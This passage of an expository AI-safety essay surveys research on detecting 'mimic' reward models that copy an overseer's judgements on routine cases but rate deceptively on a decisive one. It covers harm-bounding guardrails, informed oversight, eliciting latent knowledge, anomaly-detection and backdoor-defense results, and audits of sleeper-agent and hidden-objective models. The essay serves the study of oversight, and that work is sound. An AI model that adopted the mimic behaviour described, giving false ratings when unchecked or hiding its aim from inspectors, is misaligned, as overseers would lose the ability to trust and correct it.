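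The two rules lead to opposite decisions about the disguised backup. Suppose the mimic predicts a 1% chance of harm and the faithful model predicts 99%. The mimic has 1,024 times the faithful model's weight, so multiplying weight by predicted chance of harm gives about 10 for the mimic (1,024 × 0.01) and 0.99 for the faithful model. The simpler rule therefore uses the mimic's estimate of 1% and lets the backup through. The kept-set rule uses 99% and blocks it, if α is small enough. The theorem behind the simpler rule doesn't apply here, because it requires data that eventually distinguish the hypotheses, and the mimic agrees with the faithful model on every routine case.

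The kept-set rule also helps with the hypothesis that approval means whatever the terminal records. Bengio and colleagues discuss the equivalent for harm, where one hypothesis predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both until the recording first fails. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt without deciding which hypothesis is true.

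In an experiment, Bengio and colleagues had an agent choose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined the payoffs, which gave 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. The option exploded and ended the episode if it paid more than a certain amount, so the agent's wish for reward conflicted with its safety. Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on α:

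| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Kept set, α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, with few explosions and little reward |
| Kept set, middling α | Roughly like an ordinary weighted average, sometimes with more explosions |
| Kept set, α near 1 | Rarely blocks anything, with frequent explosions |
| Ordinary weighted average | No explosions with a strict limit on harm, frequent ones with a loose limit |

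The cautious rule had no clear advantage over simple averaging in this test. The rule is meant to handle hypotheses that agree with the truth until a critical moment, and none of the 1,024 hypotheses was designed to do that.

Bengio and colleagues presented the paper at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the paper as part of a larger research programme, which also includes a 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to agents. A forum commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that no theorem about how developers train such a system can stop somebody from adding software that turns it into an agent. Adding Arthur's rule for choosing actions would be enough to turn it into one.

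### What caution costs

Any hypothesis in the kept set, even a foolish one, can delay an action. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could rule these out by demonstrating harmless behaviour. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs only while few of them have questions, and Christiano also worried that many might stop at the same time if whatever confuses one confuses them all.

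A learner also has to run all the hypotheses it keeps. A reward model is normally a single network, which Christiano compared to keeping only the most probable hypothesis. If safety requires as many hypotheses as the ratio of mimics to faithful models, each prediction takes that many times as much computation. Running a thousand networks might be practical for rare, high-stakes decisions, but running 2^100 never will be.

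Developers could train a smaller group of networks from different random starting points and ask Hugh when the networks disagree. If each of ten networks has an independent 50% chance of becoming a mimic, the chance that at least one is faithful is 99.9%. If the same cause would make all ten mimics, that chance is only 50%, the same as for one network. Hubinger argued that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and more so as they get larger. Kosoy thought that noise during training or different starting points might supply enough variety. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes such a group as a possible step forward, but expresses reluctance to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers the relevant possibilities.

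If the policy searches widely enough, it may also find actions that every network overrates, and Hugh will not be asked about them.

### When no hypothesis is faithful

All these guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, but no program a developer can run will predict Hugh perfectly. Cohen and colleagues think this requirement can't be met in many settings. They find it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best available approximation of the person rarely causes disasters, but they haven't proved it.

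A small inaccuracy can exclude an honest approximation if the mimic is more accurate on routine cases. Suppose Hugh approves 99% of routine actions, the mimic predicts exactly 0.99, and the closest honest approximation predicts 0.98. The approximation loses only about 0.0045 bits per rating on average, but that adds up to 45 bits over ten thousand ratings. Adding the original ten-bit gap puts it 55 bits behind, and α would have to be below about 3 × 10^(−17) to keep it. After a hundred thousand ratings, it would be 460 bits behind. More routine data widens the gap because the learner gives more weight to the program with the best routine predictions, whatever that program would do elsewhere.

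A learner could be more lenient about small errors, for example by keeping any hypothesis that is accurate enough. That would keep the approximation, but it would also admit many crude hypotheses, each of which could interrupt Arthur. The right amount of leniency depends on how inaccurate the best honest model is, which the developer doesn't know.

If every hypothesis the learner has kept predicts approval for the same harmful action, the hypotheses don't disagree, so the learner doesn't ask Hugh about it. A random audit might still catch the action, with probability p. Otherwise, the developer would have to find the difference inside the model before it affects a prediction.

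## Can inspecting the model's internals expose a mimic?

On routine cases, a mimic and a faithful model differ only in how they arrive at a rating. The developer of a neural network can record all of its parameters and intermediate values, so the evidence is available, but it consists of billions of unlabelled numbers that the developer has to interpret.

### What would an inspector look for?

A mimic needs to represent the learner judging it, how someone will use its prediction, and an outcome to bring about. A faithful model of Hugh's judgement doesn't obviously need to represent any of these.

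However, a good model of Hugh might contain all three. Predicting Hugh involves representing his aims. He knows he is rating actions for an AI system, and he may be stricter when he expects Arthur to act on the answer, so an accurate model of him may represent Arthur too. A grader that assesses a suspicious backup also has to represent what a thief would want. An inspector who rejected every model that represented an aim might reject the most accurate faithful models.

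The inspector therefore has to find out how an aim affects the output. A faithful model uses Hugh's aims to predict what he would say, while a mimic makes that prediction and then chooses a rating under the influence of some other aim. One test is to change the internal value that represents whether Hugh will check the case, and nothing else. If the predicted approval of a backup then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, that is strong evidence of a mimic, because Hugh's opinion of the backup doesn't depend on whether he will look at it later. A change from 0.10 to 0.08 might only reflect Hugh's caution. The test works only if the inspector has found the right value and understood it correctly.

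Reading the code of Xu's ideal mimic wouldn't reveal its aim, because the aim belongs to simulated inhabitants who appear only when the program runs. A trained network could pose a milder version of this problem if its parameters held a general ability to plan and the aim appeared only in the values it computed for certain inputs.

### An overseer who knows what the model knows

In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. B gives a reward B(y) for each action y that A produces, and wants A to do its best by B's own standard, U. If B's estimate of U(y) is at least as good as any A could make, A can do no better than to pursue what B wants. But B can be smarter than A overall and still lack a fact that A knows about a particular action. *Informed oversight* calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents.

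One attempted solution is to let B see A's thought processes as well as its action. *Informed oversight* points out that B must then understand something about how A's mind is organised. Similarly, someone can watch every bit a program sends across a network without knowing whether an attack is under way.

In Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the overseer has to be better informed than the computation it oversees. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's expectations, E₂ for the model's, and E for those of whoever is deciding which to trust. The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations:

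E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Suppose Hugh and his assistants think a backup has a 20% chance of reaching an outsider, while the model's internal calculations imply 90%. If Hugh's team dominates the model, a person who hears both figures should still put the chance at 20%, because the team has already taken account of whatever produced the 90% figure. If the person should move towards 90%, the model contains information that the team hasn't taken into account.

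We can learn what the overseer believes by asking it. The model may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, we could assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out from its moves what it must believe about the position. The overseer has to dominate the beliefs that each such method attributes to the model. A family of question-answering systems is "ascription universal" if, for every computation, it includes a member that dominates that computation. Christiano was mainly interested in members only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee.

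His candidates included a debate between AI systems, judged by a human, in which the debaters could use the weights and internal values of the network under discussion. He thought none of the practical versions would plausibly be universal without additional mechanisms.

A universal overseer would make the safety argument short. If Arthur chooses one backup over another, the overseer must have rated it higher. Anyone who trusts the overseer's judgement above both Arthur's and their own should then agree that the chosen backup is better. With a learned approval model, the overseer must also dominate that model, because it produces the ratings.

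The main obstacle is a computation that works for reasons nobody can explain. Training searches through a great many programs and keeps one that predicts well. Its predictions deserve some trust because of their record, so an overseer that ignored them would be less well informed than the model. Christiano considers three such programs:

- One makes short deductions from a list of axioms. The overseer can follow the steps, confirm that the axioms explain the data, and conclude that they are probably true.
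- Another simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The overseer has to work out which atoms make up Alice and what the simulation implies about her. It could search for rules that connect atoms to people and keep the ones that explain the most.
- The last fills in a large table of numbers by an unfamiliar method, and one of the numbers turns out to be a good forecast. The overseer has to discover which facts about the world the other numbers represent.

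Christiano hoped that finding these connections wouldn't be much harder than finding the program, but he called his reasoning speculative. He was more worried about opaque computations like these than about AI systems that design other systems.

The overseer concludes that the axioms are true because they have predicted well, but a mimic predicts well in order to be trusted, so its record is weak evidence about how it will predict the rating that matters. To dominate a mimic, the overseer has to know what the mimic is planning. Xu's mimic is like the simulated room, except that it contains a universe instead of a room, and that universe's inhabitants instead of Alice and Bob. An overseer that met Christiano's standard would know about the inhabitants' plans, but the definition doesn't provide a way to meet that standard.

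A commenter objected that inferring beliefs from behaviour has the same problem as inferring preferences, because many incompatible explanations fit the behaviour and simplicity doesn't select the right one. In reply to another question, Christiano said that he wasn't assuming any fact about what a system really believes, because the overseer has to match every reasonable attribution of beliefs. This avoids having to choose one attribution, but "reasonable" still has no formal definition.

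### Training a network to report what it knows

A mimic that deliberately gives a false rating usually contains some estimate of the true one. If a developer could get the network to answer a separate question, "What would Hugh really say?", they could compare the answer with the rating. This resembles the SmartVault problem, in which the reporter has to give people the predictor's information about the diamond.

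On routine cases the mimic's rating is what Hugh would say, so a reporter that repeated the rating would answer every training question correctly. Something other than accuracy on those questions has to favour the truthful reporter.

Christiano and colleagues examined possible training strategies by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it could produce an untruthful reporter. One plausible situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

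They first tried to improve the training questions. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what had really happened. This catches a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. But a reporter could work out what the most careful possible observer would conclude, and it would fail only when the vault's AI used knowledge that no person had. Giving people AI assistants extends their knowledge, but training a network may uncover facts with less computation than any process people can follow.

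Later strategies penalised features that an untruthful reporter might have. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest that attracted 197 further proposals and awarded $274,000, although most resembled ideas its researchers had already considered. The table includes strategies from the original report and the contest.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour a truthful one | Counterexample |
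|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person | If the predictor is very large, translating its concepts may take more code than modelling a person |
| Computation time | A truthful reporter can look up what the predictor has already worked out | The training questions may need only easy reasoning about the person |
| Relying on the predicted video | A truthful reporter can use the facts that led to the video | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what will happen |
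| Abrupt changes in its answers | A human simulator reverses its answer once tampering becomes too fast to see | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning |
| Inconsistency between cases | A human simulator considers each case separately | A reporter could learn to satisfy the consistency checks without being truthful |
| Being useful for predicting people | A human simulator contains a model of a person | Some human simulators are hard to adapt to any other task |

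In the video counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond. He will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter under pressure to save computation might answer "safe" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

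The penalty for abrupt changes was inspired by an imagined robber who raises a screen in front of the camera. He takes a second on his first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The truthful reporter gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is gone for the first nine and safe for the tenth.

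Some of these penalties don't suit an approval model, because a penalty that works against human simulators may also remove the faithful model. Consistency checks suit it better. A developer could ask the network about two backups that differ only in whether Hugh will review them. As with the vault, though, the network might learn to give consistent but false answers.

Christiano and colleagues treated networks that contain goal-directed processes as a separate problem, which they had only a rough hope of solving. They expected methods for the vault problem to help with systems that behave well only during training, because both problems require a way to prefer an honest program over another that does equally well on the training data. They were unsure whether the problem they had concentrated on, translating between the predictor's concepts and people's, made up 50% of the remaining difficulty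 or 5%. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works in every case. Researchers are still working out how to state the problem precisely. Friedl and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams, which show how facts about the world, a system's observations and its decisions affect one another.

Experiments have used much simpler versions of the problem. Roger and colleagues (2023) generated stories with measurements that were sometimes false, and tried to detect the false ones. Mallen and colleagues (2024) trained "quirky" language models, which answer correctly in some contexts and follow a faulty rule in others. Because the researchers know which rule each answer should follow, they can check whether a method interprets the network's internals correctly.

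### Flagging a rating with an unusual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to notice when a network produces an output in an unusual way, without requiring anybody to understand the network. In the vault, the normal reason for a diamond to appear on camera is that the diamond is there. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking whether each prediction of a diamond on camera was made for the normal reason or a different one. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that people can often check whether an output is correct, but they can't reliably tell whether a normal internal mechanism produced it.

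Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment had these steps:

1. They trained each model to answer correctly when a character such as Alice appeared in the question, and to use a faulty rule when a character such as Bob appeared.
2. They ran the model on easy Alice questions and recorded its internal values. These were the trusted cases.
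3. They fitted a detector to the trusted cases, for example by measuring how far a new set of internal values lay from the trusted average.
4. They ran the model on hard questions of both kinds, with names that the detector hadn't seen, and checked whether the Bob questions received higher anomaly scores.

Each detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen Bob question a higher score than a randomly chosen Alice question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best average across tasks was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, from detectors that had seen both trusted cases and the unlabeled test questions. The best averages for detectors that had seen only trusted cases were 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. This second setup is closer to catching a mimic's first false rating.

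These averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

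A developer would learn which detector is best for a task only after the test, so they couldn't count on having chosen it. The population result should also be read with some caution, because the mix of "true" and "false" answers changed completely between the easy and hard questions. But Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on both the population and sentiment tasks, and most detectors still did little better than guessing.

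Most detectors did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer than on questions where their answers would differ. The best Llama detector had an AUROC of 0.806 when the answers agreed and 0.766 when they differed. The best Mistral detector was an exception, with 0.926 when they agreed and 0.964 when they differed. The network's internals therefore contain information about which rule is in use even when the output doesn't. This is encouraging for the search for mimics, because a mimic that still gives correct ratings would have to be found in the same way.

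But the detectors may have been responding partly to the names. In the original datasets, every normal question mentioned Alice and every faulty one mentioned Bob, whereas a mimic's false ratings would have no such label. When the datasets used sixteen names for each type of question, detection became harder on nearly every task. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports a similar drop for a method that its researchers had expected to be unaffected by names.

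Using several detectors added little. Those based on internal values mostly drew the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Detectors that measured how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. But simple combinations of the two kinds didn't improve the results. Detection was also worse on Llama, the more capable model, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique might be useful for low-stakes uses but needs to improve before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones.

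Even a weak detector could improve Hugh's audits. A random audit of 5% of Arthur's actions has a 5% chance of catching a single false rating. If Hugh instead audited the actions flagged by a detector that flags 5% of ordinary cases, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would catch about 69% of anomalies for roughly the same effort, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch about 31%. These figures assume that the scores of ordinary and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and that a mimic's false ratings look as unusual inside the network as Bob's answers did.

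That assumption depends on the trusted cases, in which the network must be known to be working normally. For an approval model, these would be routine actions that Hugh has rated himself. If the network is a mimic, it was already serving its own aim on those cases. The detector would then learn the mimic's way of working as normal, and a later false rating would have the same underlying cause as the correct ones.

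A detector might still notice a difference in the mimic's steps. On routine cases the mimic works out what Hugh would say and outputs it, while on the decisive case it outputs something else. Whether that looks unusual depends on what the detector measures and whether the network uses parts that were inactive on the trusted cases. In the experiment, the trusted cases contained only correct reasoning because the researchers had put the faulty rule in the network and knew when the network would use it.

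### When is a planted departure detectable?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a mathematical version of the inspector's task. A backdoor is a change that makes a program behave differently on particular inputs. They define a game between an attacker, who plants one, and a defender, who tries to notice it:

1. The attacker chooses a program f that answers yes or no, and the distribution from which cases come.
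2. Chance selects one case from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a second program, f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on no more than a fraction ε of cases.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary case or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole program. The attacker commits to f before the trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker can't choose an f in which the change would be invisible.

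If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is, up to a constant factor c:

max(½, 1 − c × d × ε)

Here d is the VC dimension of the programs the attacker may use, a measure of how varied they are. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which those programs can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender does well when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

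The defender can fail on the functions with seven yes-or-no inputs that Mingard and colleagues studied. If the attacker may use any of these functions, d is 128. Changing one of a function's 128 answers makes ε equal to 1/128, so d × ε is 1. The defender can only guess, because the changed function is also one of the allowed functions and nothing marks it as altered. If d is 1,000 and the programs disagree on one case in a million, d × ε is 0.001 and the defender wins almost every time, unless the constant is large.

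The rarer a program's departures from its usual behaviour, the easier they are to catch here, whereas a random audit is more likely to miss them. When the available programs are limited in variety, one that departs in very few cases must be unusual among them. The defender can exploit this by training a new program on a small random sample of the suspect program's answers, which probably includes none of the altered ones, and running it on the case in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority answer differs from the suspect program's.

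This defence is less useful against a mimic that arose in training. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call defences that rely on learning unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process is assumed to have produced the problem. In the ten-bit example, a learner trained afresh on the mimic's routine answers would again favour the mimic by 1,024 to 1, so the newly trained programs would all agree with the suspect one. The random trigger is also unrealistic, because the situation in which a mimic stops imitating the overseer depends on its aim and training.

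They see more promise in defences that examine how a program reaches its answer, and give one for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case and stops at an answer. The defender only counts how many questions the tree asked. Suppose the tree has 1,000 stopping points and every case is equally likely. A stopping point 30 questions deep receives about one case in a billion, so all such points together receive at most one in a million. An ordinary case almost never gets that far, but a change that affects very few cases needs a path about that long. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

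Nobody has a comparable check for large neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted departures can't be found efficiently, even by a defender who has the complete program. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues think the construction behind that result is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of how the network changed during training. This may be enough to find the departure.

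### Audits of models with a planted objective

In the closest practical test of an inspector, researchers give a real model an aim and ask people who don't know the aim to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about supposed errors in the reward models that developers use, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to exploit others that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams then investigated it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

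This aim is relevant to Arthur because it concerns the score itself. But the audited model was a policy that tried to earn high scores, whereas a mimic is inside the approval model and produces the scores. The successful teams also used several methods, including testing the model's behaviour and searching its training data, so their success doesn't show what inspecting the internals can achieve alone.

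Work on "sleeper agents" gives a narrower test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave untruthfully in certain conditions, and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) investigated whether probes, which are simple classifiers of a network's internal values, could detect this. Johnston and colleagues built a similar detector for their quirky models, but it was much less effective there. On Mistral, the detector trained on examples of common misconceptions reached an average AUROC of only 0.642. A method that detects one planted behaviour may therefore fail on another, even when researchers know what kind of behaviour to look for.

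The search for a mimic would lack several advantages of these audits. To plant an aim, researchers have to train the model on something that conveys it, and an auditor can look for that material. A mimic's training data may contain only Hugh's honest ratings. The researchers also know that the aim is present, so they can tell whether an audit has succeeded. If an inspector finds nothing in an ordinary approval model, the model may be faithful or the inspection may have missed something. A mimic that understood how developers inspect models would also have a reason to avoid detection, unlike a faulty rule such as Bob's.

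For these reasons, success against a planted objective shows that the tools can work, but they would probably find a mimic less often. One model and four teams are also far too few to estimate a success rate, especially for a different kind of target. Suppose, generously, that an inspection would miss only one mimic in four and never reject a faithful model. After a clean result, a developer who had thought a mimic as likely as not would lower that probability to 20%, but one who had put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of a mimic would lower them only to 256 to 1.

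What the developer does after finding a mimic also matters. Suppose the inspection improves and misses only one mimic in ten, and the developer discards every network that fails and trains another until one passes. If 1% of training runs produce a mimic, the network that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being one. If half of them do, the chance is about 9%. But if the cause lies in the data or the method, so that 99.9% of runs produce a mimic, the developer will need about ten attempts on average to get a pass, and the network that passes will still have about a 99% chance of being a mimic.
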